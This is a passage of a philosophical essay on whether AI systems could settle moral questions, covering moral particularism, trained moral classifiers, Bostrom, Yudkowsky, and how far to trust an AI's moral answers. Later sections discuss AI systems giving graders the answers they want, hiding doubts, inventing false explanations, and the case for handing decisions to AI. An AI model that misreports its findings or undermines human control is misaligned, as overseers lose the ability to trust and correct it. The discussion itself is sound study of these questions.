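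Shelly Kagan objected to this reasoning in *The additive fallacy* (1988). The inference works only if a factor that matters in one case makes a difference in every case. Kagan traced that idea to what he called the additive assumption, that the moral status of an act is the sum of the separate contributions of its features. Other pairs of cases seem to support the opposite conclusion. Suppose a runaway cart is heading for a stranger, and Ruth could stop it by driving her new car into its path, which would wreck the car. She doesn't, and the stranger dies. Now suppose Ruth's car is itself heading for the stranger, and she could save him by steering into a wall, which would also wreck the car. She drives straight on and kills him. Most people would think this much worse, though in both cases a stranger dies because Ruth wanted to keep her car.

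If each pair of cases settled the matter, killing would be both worse and no worse than letting die. Kagan also asked why the features of an act should combine by addition and not, say, by multiplication. A made-up rule shows how much this can matter. Under this rule, a death counts 100 points against the agent, and the burden of preventing it counts as an excuse. That burden counts in full for someone who lets another person die, but only a tenth of it counts for someone who kills. Suppose that preventing the death would be a 60-point burden for Ruth, and that Smith and Jones would face no burden that could excuse them.

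| | Cost of preventing the death | Blame for letting die | Blame for killing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cousin in the bath | 0 | 100 − 0 = 100 | 100 − 0 = 100 |
| The stranger and the car | 60 | 100 − 60 = 40 | 100 − 6 = 94 |

Under this single rule, the difference between killing and letting die matters a great deal in Ruth's case. It does not matter at all in Rachels's, because it only changes how much an excuse counts, and there is no excuse in that case. Kagan's objection therefore applies to theories that add up separate contributions, but not to CALM theories in general. A CALM theory needs elements and rules, and the rules can let one element change the effect of another, as in the small network that computes "exactly one".

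### Reasons that change sides

Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of the view that morality doesn't depend on principles, goes further than Kagan. He argues that a feature that counts in favor of an act in one case can count against it in another, or not count at all. Philosophers call this holism about reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a funny remark. Its humor is often a reason to make it, but may be no reason at all if the remark is also offensive, and at a funeral it could be a reason to keep quiet. The humor counts only if the audience will appreciate it, and it counts for more if the mood is too gloomy.

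Ethics could be holistic and still fit the CALM format. Someone could turn the example into a rule that gives the humor one point if the audience will enjoy it and it offends nobody, and otherwise none, then doubles the point if the mood is too gloomy and makes it negative at a funeral. Generalists, who think morality has principles, often reply this way. They point out that Kant arguably thought another person's happiness counts in favor of an act only when the moral law permits both the happiness and the way of getting it. On that view, a principle determines how the importance of happiness varies from case to case.

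So Dancy needs the stronger claim that no finite rule takes all the reasons in a situation and returns the verdict. Selim Berker, who named this claim "noncombinatorialism" in 2007, argued that it leaves Dancy without a clear idea of what a reason is. Dancy says a reason counts in favor of an act, but if there is no rule for how reasons produce a verdict, it is hard to say what "counting in favor" means.

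Both sides accept that two situations can't differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. So in principle, an endless table could list every possible situation with the right verdict beside it. Both sides agree that such a table wouldn't be a moral principle, because it would be full of irrelevant detail and would explain nothing.

If Dancy is right, people make sound moral judgments in a domain that has no laws of combination, so CALM can't be a limit on what people can judge. People could still miss some moral truths if "no finite rule" means that no computer program, however long, could give the right verdict in every possible case. If a computer could in principle simulate a person's brain, that person's verdicts would follow a finite program, so they would have to be wrong or missing in some cases. The same would be true of any AI system that runs on a digital computer, though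 different minds might miss different truths.

Dancy's claim is more plausible if it means only that no set of principles short enough for people to state and learn gives the right verdicts. A brain can store a skill in trillions of connections, and what it stores need not all fit into a list of rules. On this reading, people can judge more than they can explain, and CALM could still limit the moral theories they find intelligible. McGinn could easily accept this, since he already separates common sense from reflection. But a more intelligent mind would have no missing theory to discover. It could be wiser than people about particular cases, and it would fail as they have if it tried to write down the principles of ethics.

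But the ease of moral judgment isn't strong evidence for Dancy. John McDowell, whose work inspired many of Dancy's allies, describes a good person as someone who "sees situations in a certain distinctive way" and doesn't work out what to do from universal principles. Generalists reply that people also recognize ungrammatical sentences at once, even though grammar has rules. They add that people could hardly learn to judge new situations well if the old ones had no pattern.

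### Networks trained on moral cases

When challenged to explain how anyone could learn right from wrong without principles, Dancy pointed to neural networks, which learn from examples. Marcello Guarini began publishing tests of the idea in 2006. *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences* (Guarini, 2013) describes a network that is tiny by modern standards, with eight input units, 24 hidden units and one output. In every case it classifies, Jack or Jill kills the other or lets the other die, usually with some motive or consequence. For example, killing to make money is impermissible, while killing in self-defense to protect many innocent people is permissible.

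Guarini chose some of the training verdicts to match a common combination of views about abortion. In 1971 the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined that a violinist's admirers kidnap you and connect him to your body to keep him alive. He will die if you disconnect yourself. Many people think you may do so, and Thomson argued that a woman who is pregnant because of rape is in a similar position. Some people accept the verdict about the violinist but reject abortion even after rape, because they think disconnecting the violinist only lets him die while abortion kills. So Guarini trained the network to permit letting someone die to escape an imposed burden, but to forbid killing for the same purpose.

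Guarini then compared the network's internal states for 326 cases. In one, Jill kills Jack to escape an imposed burden, which spares her nine months in bed and an invasion of her privacy. The network classified this as impermissible, as it had learned to do. But its internal state for the case was closer to those for permissible cases than to those for impermissible ones, because features such as escaping an imposed burden had often appeared in permissible cases. Guarini suggests that something similar may happen in people who change their minds about abortion after hearing about the violinist. They may already represent the two cases as similar, and the argument makes them notice that they judge the cases differently.

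This result doesn't help Dancy much. The network learned without anyone stating a principle, but Guarini found it useful to interpret its states in terms of features that push toward one verdict but can be outweighed by others. Philosophers call a rule describing such a push a contributory standard, and Dancy rejects these too. Guarini had already used similar networks to raise doubts about Dancy's suggestion in *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* (2010). The evidence is limited because, as with the ARC-style puzzles, the researcher built the cases from a short list of reusable features and so was likely to find them in the network.

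Later systems learned from far more varied examples. In 2021 Liwei Jiang, Yejin Choi and colleagues introduced Delphi, a language model trained on about 1.7 million human moral judgments of everyday situations. Human raters agreed with up to 92.1% of its answers on new cases. Its answers also depended on context in the way holists emphasize. It labeled killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save your child okay, and killing a bear to please your child wrong. But users soon found that it would approve of genocide if they added that it made everybody happy. Happiness usually counts in favor of an act, and Delphi seems to have given it weight even where it should have had none.

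General language models can do this without special training. In 2023 Danica Dillion and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios and people's average ratings. Two years later, Dillion and other colleagues found that Americans rated GPT-4o's moral advice as slightly more trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than that of the philosopher who writes The New York Times's ethics column.

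Like the *TASTE* test, these studies score models against human opinion, so at best they show that a model can reproduce human verdicts or present them persuasively. Averages also hide the questions on which people disagree most. If 60% of people think an act is permissible, a model that predicts 60% is exactly right about people's opinions, but its prediction isn't a judgment about whether the act is permissible. Current models are much more capable, but they also learn about morality mostly from human writing and from feedback that reflects human opinions.

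A model could go beyond human verdicts by finding where they conflict, as Guarini's network did on a small scale. People rarely compare more than a few cases at a time. Guarini calculates that 100 cases allow about a million comparisons of the form "A is more like B than it is like C". A person reading one comparison per second would need more than 11 days without sleep just to read them. If likeness works in both directions, a computer could check them all for consistency in well under a second, because such comparisons conflict only when they form a loop. For example, nobody can consistently say that A is more like B than C, that C is more like A than B, and that B is more like C than A. Guarini thinks the check would be hopeless because testing every combination of true and false would take 2^1,000,000 steps, but the computer would only need to search for loops.

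Finding a conflict doesn't show how to resolve it. Someone who judges the violinist and abortion differently could become consistent by permitting abortion or by forbidding anyone to disconnect the violinist. Guarini doubts that it would help people to be told only that one set of verdicts is more coherent than another. They would want to know which similarities mattered and why. A system that could explain this might improve human moral thinking considerably, but it would do so by comparing more cases than people have time for, and people could check each conflict it found.

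### Why people keep disagreeing

McGinn takes centuries of disagreement in philosophy as a sign that the answers are closed to humans. People have disagreed about morality for at least as long, but there are several other explanations for moral disagreement.

Moral disagreement could persist for several reasons. There may be no moral facts for people to agree on. The questions may be hard but answerable in time, as mathematicians eventually answer hard questions. Some disputes also depend on unsettled facts, such as whether the death penalty deters murder. Interests and upbringing can distort people's judgment too. Slaveholders had an obvious motive to believe that slavery was permissible, and many of their neighbors had grown up hearing that it was. The remaining possibility is closure, meaning that the answers are beyond human understanding.

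| Explanation | Would informed, impartial people come to agree? | What could a non-human mind add? |
|---|---|---|
| There are no moral facts | Not necessarily | No discoveries about what is right |
| The questions are hard but answerable | Yes, eventually | Speed |
| Interest or culture distorts judgment | Yes, largely | An impartial view, if it hasn't learned the same distortions |
| People are closed to the answers | Not necessarily | Answers that people could never reach |

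Only closure is a limit that a non-human mind might overcome but people could not overcome themselves. Distortion is a bias, which people sometimes overcome without help. Almost nobody now defends slavery, though educated people defended it openly two centuries ago. This fits the idea that people can slowly reach moral answers once fewer of them profit from the wrong ones. It doesn't prove that there are moral facts, because people's feelings can also become more alike over time.

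Human disagreement isn't enough to show whether moral facts are closed to humans or don't exist, because even impartial people could stay divided forever in either case. McGinn can say that the problem of consciousness must have an answer, since consciousness obviously exists. There is no equally obvious reason to think that every moral dispute has an answer. An argument for closure in ethics therefore needs a separate argument that moral facts exist, and McGinn's list of failed theories doesn't provide one.

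People who think about consciousness are often baffled and can't imagine what a solution would look like, but people who argue about abortion or eating meat usually aren't baffled, and many are certain that they know the answer. Their disagreement looks more like a result of distortion, or of conflicting feelings, than of closure.

### What a closed moral question would be like

Many moral questions have only a few possible answers, and people can state them all. For example, if there is a fact of the matter about eating meat, it is either permissible or not. Since people already have the concepts to express the true answer, such a question could be closed to them only if they were unable to tell which answer is true or to understand why.

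A missing concept could still lead people to the wrong answer. Beings with no concept of consent, for example, might understand pain and health and have surgeons who operate on anyone who would benefit, without asking. If someone asked them whether this was wrong, they would understand the question and confidently say no. Unlike McGinn's continuous-thinkers, who are puzzled that objects can be divided, these beings wouldn't notice that anything was missing. If people lack a moral concept in the same way, they may not be baffled by anything, and a long record of disagreement wouldn't help them find the gap.

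It would be hard to establish that a moral truth is closed to humans. People acquired the idea of informed consent in medicine fairly recently, and their brains didn't have to change first, so a concept that a society lacks may be one it can learn. A moral truth would be closed to people only if they couldn't learn the concept it depends on from anyone, including a being that already had it.

Other moral questions could be closed because they depend on one of the problems on McGinn's list. Whether it is cruel to boil a lobster depends on whether lobsters feel pain, and whether a criminal deserves to suffer may depend on what free will is. If people can't understand how brains produce experience, they may never be sure which animals or machines have it. These questions could be closed even if no moral facts are mysterious, since someone could be certain that causing needless pain is wrong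 and still not know whether boiling a lobster causes any.

A first-order moral question seems most likely to be closed to people when it depends on an explanation of consciousness. A mind that escaped McGinn's limits would also have the most to offer here, because such an explanation would bear directly on how people should treat other creatures. But partial answers may be enough in practice. People use dogs' behavior and nervous systems to judge that dogs feel pain, and they didn't need to solve the mind-body problem first.

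### A theory nobody can believe

The philosopher Bart Streumer has argued for a different kind of human limit in ethics. He defends the error theory, according to which moral judgments are beliefs that ascribe properties such as wrongness, and nothing has these properties. Streumer extends the theory to all normative judgments, including judgments about what people have reason to believe. He thinks that this theory is true and that nobody can believe it, himself included. In outline, his argument goes like this:

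1. If the error theory is true, there are no reasons to believe anything, because being a reason is a normative property.
2. Anyone who understands the theory well enough knows that it has this consequence.
3. Nobody can believe something while also believing that there is no reason to believe it.
4. So nobody who understands the error theory well enough can believe it.

Streumer thinks this protects the theory from some objections. Many philosophers reject it because they find it incredible, but if he is right, they would find it incredible even if it were true. He adds that people can come close to believing it by believing different parts of it at different times.

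According to Streumer, people can't accept the error theory. This isn't cognitive closure, because they have all the concepts they need to state the theory and can follow the arguments for and against it. Vlerick and Boudry would say that people have representational access to it, and it may even make intuitive sense to them. McGinn's view is about answers that people can't find, whereas the error theory would be an answer that philosophers have already found but can't accept.

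The third step is the most doubtful. Someone afraid of flying may believe that the plane will crash while admitting that there is no reason to think so, though this may be a feeling rather than a full belief. An error theorist could also reply that people don't need reasons in Streumer's sense. It might be enough to believe that the evidence makes a theory probable, and whether it does could be an ordinary, non-normative fact.

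If the step is right, it probably holds because of what belief is, not because of how human brains work. Any AI system that has beliefs would then also be unable to believe the error theory. A system that only assigned probabilities to sentences, without any notion of a reason, might give the theory a high probability. People could check its calculations, find no mistake, and still be unable to believe its conclusion.

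## What it would take for AI to settle a moral question

Suppose an AI system announced that eating meat is wrong. Even if the system had escaped every limit of human thought, its announcement would settle the question only if four conditions held:

1. There is an answer. Eating meat really is wrong, or it really isn't.
2. The system can reach that answer.
3. The system reports the answer it reached, and not one that its users or developers would prefer.
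4. People can rightly accept the report, meaning that they have good enough grounds to believe it.

Each condition can fail while the others hold. Someone who gives each one an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should put the chance that all four hold at about 41% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). McGinn's conjecture directly concerns only whether a mind can reach an answer, and most hopes for AI in ethics concern the same thing.

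### Answers that come with a check

The conditions are easiest to meet in mathematics. When Claude found a faster method for 3SUM, nobody had to decide whether to trust it, because Lean could check the proof. Lean's kernel, a small program that experts can inspect, checks each step. It accepts only valid proofs, even if the author is dishonest or thinks in a way that no human understands.

Checking an answer helps most when it is easier than finding one. Most people would need a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051. If a machine gives them 83 and 97, they can check it in a minute.

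The proof checker Lean could confirm that "eating meat is wrong" follows from "causing needless suffering is wrong" and "eating meat causes needless suffering". But someone who doubts the conclusion will doubt one of the premises, and Lean can't show whether a premise is true. Mathematicians also start from premises they can't prove, but nearly all of them accept the same ones.

Calculating doesn't help either if the dispute is about what to calculate. Suppose a government could bring about a population of 10 people with a welfare of 100 each or one of 1,000 people with a welfare of 5 each. Totalists add up everyone's welfare, so they prefer the larger population, by 5,000 to 1,000. Critical-level theorists think that an extra life makes the world better only if its welfare is above some level, say 10, so they subtract 10 from each person's welfare before adding. They prefer the smaller population,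 by 900 to −5,000. A computer can verify both sums, but neither sum shows which theory is right. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, uses these theories to show how much could depend on such questions, since the best world according to totalism might be actively bad according to its rival. (Bentham's Bulldog is the pen name of Matthew Adelstein, who blogs about ethics.)

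### Deferring to a better judge

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2014) proposed a "principle of epistemic deference", which says that people should defer to the opinion of a superintelligence, an AI far better than people at thinking, whenever they can. His reason is that it would probably be right more often than people on most topics. He thinks people especially need this help in ethics. No ethical theory has the support of most philosophers, so most philosophers must be wrong. Earlier generations also held moral beliefs that now seem appalling, and people today probably hold some too. If developers permanently built their current moral beliefs into a superintelligence, they could be building in their mistakes.

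Bostrom's alternative is to give the AI an abstract goal and let it work out the details. One version, which he calls "moral rightness", is to do what is morally right. The designers can tell the AI to switch to another goal or shut itself down if it concludes that there are probably no moral truths.

It is harder to guarantee that the AI could reach the moral truth, since being right on most topics doesn't imply being right about ethics. Bostrom describes how a very capable system could fail if its designers gave it starting probabilities that rule out irreducible moral facts. Updating on evidence multiplies a starting probability by some factor, so a probability of zero stays at zero. Such an AI would be closed to those facts but could still be extremely good at everything else, so its other successes wouldn't reveal the gap.

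People might also not want to follow a correct moral answer. In Bostrom's hypothetical example, the right act is always the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering. An AI that knew this might convert everything it could reach into machinery for producing pleasure, killing everyone in the process. Bostrom would rather keep the Milky Way for people and other creatures and let the AI convert the other hundred billion galaxies. This would sacrifice only about a hundred-billionth of the possible good, but he accepts that it means not giving morality absolute priority.

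Designers could require people to review the AI's plans before it acts, one of the options Bostrom lists. This would offer some protection against both mistakes and unwelcome truths. But reviewers would probably also reject correct answers they couldn't make sense of, so the AI could improve on human judgment only as far as the reviewers could follow it.

### What people would think with more time

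Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, proposed a goal that stays closer to human judgment. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. In one sense Fred wants box B, because he would ask for it if he knew what was inside. Yudkowsky suggests that a superintelligence should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, had grown closer to the people they wish they were, and had developed together for longer. It should then act where these extrapolated wishes agree.

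The proposal doesn't need moral facts, because there may be things people would want on reflection even if nothing is objectively right. If people's extrapolated wishes are too unpredictable or contradictory, the AI is supposed to ask its programmers or shut itself down. This caution would leave the most disputed moral questions unsettled.

William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research nonprofit Forethought, and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Better Futures* that we should not expect most people to converge on the correct moral view and act on it, even with the help of advanced AI. If moral truth doesn't depend on what people want, it could be so strange or demanding that people who learned it would not be moved by it. If it does depend on what people want, different people may reach different conclusions even after reflection.

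Extrapolation also preserves any limit that comes from the form of human thought. Yudkowsky writes that the process "passes through, and extrapolates, the human psychology of decision-making". If an AI had to predict what McGinn's continuous-thinkers would believe about matter after another million years of thought, it would correctly predict a series of theories in which objects have no gaps inside them. It would do so even if it knew all about atoms itself.

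More time removes only limits caused by a lack of time, and more knowledge helps only if people can take it in. Yudkowsky's condition that people "knew more" could include knowledge of the moral truth, but the AI would then have to discover that truth by some other method before it could work out what people who knew it would want.

Making the extrapolated people more intelligent might help. Yudkowsky extends "thought faster" to include thinking smarter, for example with more neurons, which could give people new ways of thinking. But he notes that this would make their extrapolated wishes more "distant", meaning harder to explain to them as they are now. Fred would agree about the box immediately, but he might need years of education to accept some of his other extrapolated wishes, and he would be unable to understand the most distant ones.

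Yudkowsky therefore thinks an AI should be more willing to forbid things than to require them on the basis of very distant wishes. In his example, there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would place a huge value on cheesecake for reasons nobody today could grasp. He thinks the AI should probably stop people from destroying cheesecakes, but that the 80% chance may not be a good reason to encourage them to fill their lives with cheesecake. The AI could use answers that humans cannot understand, but mostly to decide what to forbid.

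Whether the limit matters depends on what moral truth is. Yudkowsky calls the reply he would give after all this reflection "the right answer". If moral truth is whatever people would accept on ideal reflection, they couldn't still miss it after reflecting that way. But if strong moral realists are right, extrapolation could miss some moral facts forever.

### Philosophy as humans would do it

Joe Carlsmith (2026), in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, asks for something more modest. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes here for himself. He thinks AI systems will often have to apply human concepts such as honesty to situations that no human has faced. In some cases there may be no single correct way to do this. For instance, he doubts that there is only one right way to extend people's existing moral practices to the use of pigs in medical experiments. But people could still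 care that an AI does it in a way they would endorse on reflection, so he calls the goal "human-like" philosophy rather than correct philosophy.

He divides the task into capability and disposition. An AI needs to be good at the kind of philosophy people would endorse and to actually do philosophy that way. He expects capable systems to acquire the ability eventually and worries more about the disposition.

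An AI that did philosophy the way humans would on reflection would share any limits that human reflection can't remove. But that may matter less for the cases Carlsmith has in mind, which are mostly beyond people because of their size and speed. In one, a superintelligence has to decide whether a complicated interaction involving a million bots is manipulative. No person could follow the interaction, but manipulation is a human concept, and the AI could apply it to the details much as a computer applies ordinary arithmetic to a billion numbers.

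Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, argues in *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* that training may work against an AI's ability to reason well about ethics. He reasons that nobody has solved metaethics, so a competent thinker should be uncertain about what values are. There might, for example, be an objective morality that sometimes requires acting against human wishes. An AI that took this possibility seriously couldn't be certain that it should always do what humans want. Training it to be certain could therefore distort its reasoning, perhaps by pushing it to conclude that there are no moral facts, or teach it to hide its doubts.

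A commenter replied that developers could separate these roles, with one system doing philosophical research without any goals of its own at stake and other systems carrying out instructions. As the commenter acknowledged, it is unclear whether this would work, but it would at least remove one reason for the research system to give a convenient answer.

Dai also thinks that solving such problems probably requires a breakthrough in metaphilosophy, the study of how philosophical reasoning works and when to trust it. Dai says the solution would have to be so convincing that everyone ends up agreeing with it. Such a method would do for philosophy roughly what the kernel does for mathematics. People would need to understand the method, but not every answer a machine reached with it. Nobody has such a method yet, and if McGinn is right about how people know moral truths, they might never be able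 to find one without help.

### How much an AI's answer should count

Even without a way to check an AI's answer, people can treat it as evidence. The strength of that evidence depends mostly on how likely it is that the system can reach the truth.

Suppose Dana gives a moral claim M a credence (a degree of belief) of 0.5. She thinks there is a 20% chance that a certain AI system can reach the truth about M. If it can, it is right 95% of the time. If it can't, it asserts M half the time, whether or not M is true. The system then asserts M.

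- If M is true, the chance of this was 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.59.
- If M is false, the chance was 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.41.

Dana first thought M was as likely to be true as false, so her new credence should be 0.59 ÷ (0.59 + 0.41) = 0.59. The table shows how this credence changes with the chance that the system can reach the truth.

| Chance that the system can reach the truth | Dana's credence in M after the answer |
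|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 0.725 |
| 0.9 | 0.905 |
| 1 | 0.95 |

The system's confidence or eloquence should not affect the result unless it is evidence that the system can reach the truth.

Dana's starting view still counts. If she had begun with a credence of 0.1 in M, even a system with a 90% chance of reaching the truth would raise it only to about 0.51. Some philosophers think an expert's view should replace a layperson's own reasons. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) considers this view for AI systems that outperform human experts, and argues that people should instead add the system's answer to the rest of their evidence. That seems especially sensible in ethics, where it is hard to establish who the experts are.

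A record in mathematics could raise Dana's estimate that the system can reach moral truths, but only up to a point. Suppose she thinks it is 50% likely that the system is an excellent reasoner, and 25% likely that success in ethics depends entirely on excellent reasoning. If ethics depends on something else, such as starting with the right intuitions, she gives the system a 10% chance of reaching moral truths. Her estimate is therefore 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.2. The system then proves a hundred hard theorems, which makes her certain that it is an excellent reasoner. Her estimate rises to 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.325, and the system's assertion of M now raises her credence in M to about 0.65. Another thousand theorems wouldn't raise it any further, because her remaining doubt is about ethics.

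To do better, Dana needs evidence that skill carries over from one field to another. The researcher Carl Shulman has a plan for collecting it, which *Can AI do philosophy?* by Bentham's Bulldog calls arguably the most promising proposal. Developers would train several superintelligent systems to reason in different ways. Some might rely more on intuition, while others might give more weight to simpler theories. The developers would test which way of reasoning works best on questions with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics, science and forecasting. They would then trust the systems that reason that way on questions whose answers can't be checked.

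The plan would be quite informative if the same way of reasoning worked best in many very different fields. But all of those fields would have checkable answers. On *TASTE*, models that excel at verifiable tasks were poor at judging research proposals, which is some evidence that their skill doesn't carry over easily. Bentham's Bulldog also concedes that reasoning might only make a system's beliefs consistent. A system that started with the wrong moral intuitions could then end up with beliefs that were consistent but false.

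Mathematicians can also explain why a good prover gets proofs right, since a proof is a series of steps that follow rules. No one has a similar explanation of how people come to know moral truths. So even researchers who could read a model's entire internal state would not know what to look for as a sign of moral knowledge.

Bentham's Bulldog nevertheless puts the odds at about 60% that people could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions. His best reason is that people seem to know some things that nobody can check, such as that stars still exist after they have moved beyond the visible universe. Evolution didn't select people for philosophy, so whatever gives them this ability might arise in machines too. McGinn would object that an ability that arose this way could easily be narrow. This objection is weaker here than for consciousness,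 though, because people do seem to have some moral knowledge, such as that cruelty is wrong.

### Ladders and crowds

Bentham's Bulldog also proposes training AI systems to do philosophy in stages. Because good philosophy is usually easier to recognize than to produce, human philosophers could train systems that are somewhat better at philosophy than they are. Those systems would then judge and train the next generation, and so on. The judges would assess the quality of the reasoning rather than whether they agreed with the conclusion.

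Small errors could add up. If each of ten steps had a 95% chance of preserving good judgment, the chance that all ten did would be about 60%. A more basic problem is that the first judges are human. If there are good explanations that people can't recognize as good, human judges would mark them down at the first step, and later systems would learn from judges trained not to give them. The ladder could therefore take AI well past the best human philosophers at the kind of philosophy humans recognize, but the AI would tend to keep whatever limits that kind of philosophy has.

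Agreement among several systems would be stronger evidence than one system's answer if they don't share the same errors. Suppose ten systems all assert M, and each has a 20% chance of being able to reach the truth. If the systems are independent, Dana's credence in M should rise from 0.5 to about 0.97. If they are effectively copies that always give the same answer, it should rise only to 0.59, as it would with one system. Today's language models are far from independent, because they learn from much of the same human writing and their developers train them in similar ways.

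### Whether the system reports what it found

A system might find the right answer and then give a different one. Suppose Dana thinks there is a 90% chance that the system could reach the truth but only a 50% chance that it would report it faithfully. She should then give it a 45% chance of being a truthful source. If its unfaithful answers were no better than coin flips, her credence in M would rise to 0.70 instead of 0.905.

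Training could make a system unfaithful in this way. If developers reward a model for high-scoring answers, it may learn to give whatever answer its grader wants, even when it has worked out a better one. Dai's example of an AI that learns to hide its doubts about serving humans would be a case of this.

In mathematics, this tendency does little harm when the grader is a proof checker, because the best way to pass is to be right. In ethics, the grader is usually a person or a model trained on people's judgments. A system that tries to please such a grader would give the moral answers its graders already favor, so its agreement would give people no new evidence that those answers are right.

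Unwelcome answers would then be the most informative. Suppose the people who trained a system believe that M is false. There is a 20% chance that the system can reach the truth and report it, in which case it is right 95% of the time. Otherwise, it always answers that M is false. If it answers that M is false, Dana's credence in M should fall only from 0.5 to 0.45. If it answers that M is true, her credence should rise to 0.95, because a system that only repeated its trainers' view would never give that answer.

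Real systems also make strange mistakes for no clear reason. If the system asserted M by mistake in a tenth of the remaining cases, its assertion of M would raise her credence to only 0.75. Developers may well also train systems not to give answers that seem weird. Forethought's interview with Adelstein discusses the danger that this kind of selection could lock in mediocre moral views. Such training would also remove the answers people could learn the most from.

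### Accepting an answer without the reasons

McGinn remarks in a note to his 1993 book that people could not follow a Martian's solution to a problem that is closed to them. Such a solution for consciousness would be nearly useless to them as an explanation. First-order moral questions are different because people can often understand every possible answer. If a trustworthy Martian told them that boiling lobsters is wrong, they would know what to stop doing, even if they couldn't follow the reason.

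Philosophers disagree about whether people should accept moral claims in this way. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Alison Hills imagines Eleanor, who enjoys eating meat but has realized that it raises moral questions. A reliable friend tells her that it is wrong, and she believes this without thinking further. Hills allows that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong. But Eleanor lacks moral understanding, because she couldn't explain why it is wrong or judge a similar case. Hills argues that people need this understanding to be good and to act well, so they have a strong reason to think moral questions through for themselves.

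Paulina Sliwa argued in 2012 that people regularly ask friends for moral advice, and that there is usually nothing wrong with this. David Enoch argued in 2014 that refusing to defer to someone else's moral judgment can itself be wrong. Someone who knows that a friend has better moral judgment is more likely to harm others if she trusts her own. Also in 2014, Robert Howell imagined an app called Google Morals that answers any moral question correctly. He thought that its users could have true moral beliefs and still lack virtues, since their beliefs might have little to do with their characters and feelings.

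Sliwa and Enoch are more convincing about whether to follow moral advice, and Hills about what is lost by following it. Someone who stops boiling lobsters on good advice spares the lobsters even without understanding why. But someone who only follows advice can't correct it when it is wrong, and that matters more when the advice comes from an AI of unknown reliability than from a friend with a long record. Enoch's argument assumes the adviser is known to be more reliable than the person being advised, and nobody has established this for an AI system.

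People also don't need certainty to act. Suppose Dana thinks that continuing to boil lobsters would be 10 units bad if boiling them is wrong, and that giving it up would be 6 units bad for her. She should give it up if her credence that it is wrong is above 0.6. A credence of 0.59 would be too low, but she would reach 0.65 after seeing the system's mathematical record. So an AI's answer could reasonably change what people do long before it settled the question.

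People may also reject an answer they are capable of accepting. Shryock (2025), in *People are skeptical of AI's role in moral decision-making, study finds*, describes research in which people preferred human moral advisers to AI ones, even when both gave the same advice. General distrust of AI in ethics may be reasonable at the moment, but it would also lead people to reject a system that deserved their trust.

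The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) argues in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* that advanced AI will be unable to explain some of its decisions accurately, and that people won't understand some of the accurate explanations it does give. For example, a neural network might use a hundred facts about an applicant to decide whether to approve a mortgage. A complete list of the facts and their weights would tell the applicant very little. Naming the two most important facts would be clearer but inaccurate, since the other 98 also affected the decision.

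He supports this with a counting argument. There are eight strings of three 0s and 1s but only seven shorter strings, including the empty one, so no method can shorten all eight without losing information. The same is true of full descriptions of decisions, so some have no shorter version that is completely accurate.

But it doesn't follow that any moral truth is like that. An explanation can also leave out details and still be correct about what matters. We can explain why ice floats without giving the position of each molecule. Yampolskiy's argument would apply more directly to ethics if Dancy were right that no short set of principles gives the right verdicts. Even then, people could follow the reasons in a particular case, as they do when a friend explains why a joke would hurt someone.

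Yampolskiy also warns that an advanced AI could invent believable but false explanations, much as adults tell small children that a stork brings babies. A satisfying explanation is therefore not proof that a system is being honest.

### Giving AI the decision

People could also let an AI make moral decisions without settling whether its answers are true. Bentham's Bulldog thinks they eventually should, since AI systems could become wiser, more virtuous and faster than people. He compares this to electing representatives. Before people hand over most important decisions, he would want evidence that the systems are not secretly pursuing other goals, are willing to change their values after reflection, and have handled less important decisions well. He would also like them to hold some moral views that people don't. Such views might be signs of insight or mistakes, and people would have trouble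 telling which.

Most of his other tests concern conduct that people can observe, like running a company well. Passing them would show that a system is competent and reliable, but it would be weaker evidence that the system is right about questions like how to weigh the welfare of people who don't exist yet.

Many people think such a handover could be catastrophic, with humans losing control of institutions and, gradually, of resources. Bentham's Bulldog replies that keeping humans in charge could leave far more beings without a say, because conscious machines might eventually vastly outnumber people. He adds that on several plausible views, the quality of decisions matters more than who makes them.

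Letting an AI govern is different from letting it drive a car, because people who delegate driving already agree on what good driving is. They want to arrive safely, and they can tell whether they did. Governing involves choosing between goals, so letting an AI govern would mean accepting its answers to moral questions. Who should have authority is also a separate question from who is right. Someone could think that an AI gives better moral answers than any parliament and still want parliament to decide.

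MacAskill gives a reason to keep decisions reversible in either case. In an interview with Rob Wiblin (2026), he argued that people know too little about what the best future would be to aim directly for it, and that locking in today's best guesses could make undetected errors permanent. Locking in an AI's best guesses carries the same risk, at least until people have a much better way to check them. A society needs less confidence in an AI's moral answers to act on them if it keeps the power to change course.

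### Arguments that people can follow

AI could also help settle moral questions without exceeding human limits, by finding arguments that people can follow once they see them. Claude's 3SUM algorithm used ideas that had been in print for decades, and the grandmasters could learn plans from AlphaZero that they hadn't found themselves. Moral philosophy may contain similar discoveries that people have missed only because they haven't looked in the right place.

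Derek Parfit found an argument of this kind in the twentieth century. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he compared populations of different sizes. The numbers here are only an illustration:

- In A, there are 10 people with a welfare of 100 each.
- A+ has the same 10 people, plus another 10 with a welfare of 40 each. The extra people have lives worth living, and their existence harms nobody, so A+ seems no worse than A.
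- In B, there are 20 people with a welfare of 75 each. B has more total welfare than A+ (1,500 against 1,400), a higher average and complete equality, so B seems better than A+.

It seems to follow that B is better than A, although everyone in A is better off than anyone in B. Repeating the argument leads to the conclusion that an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living is also better than A. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion.

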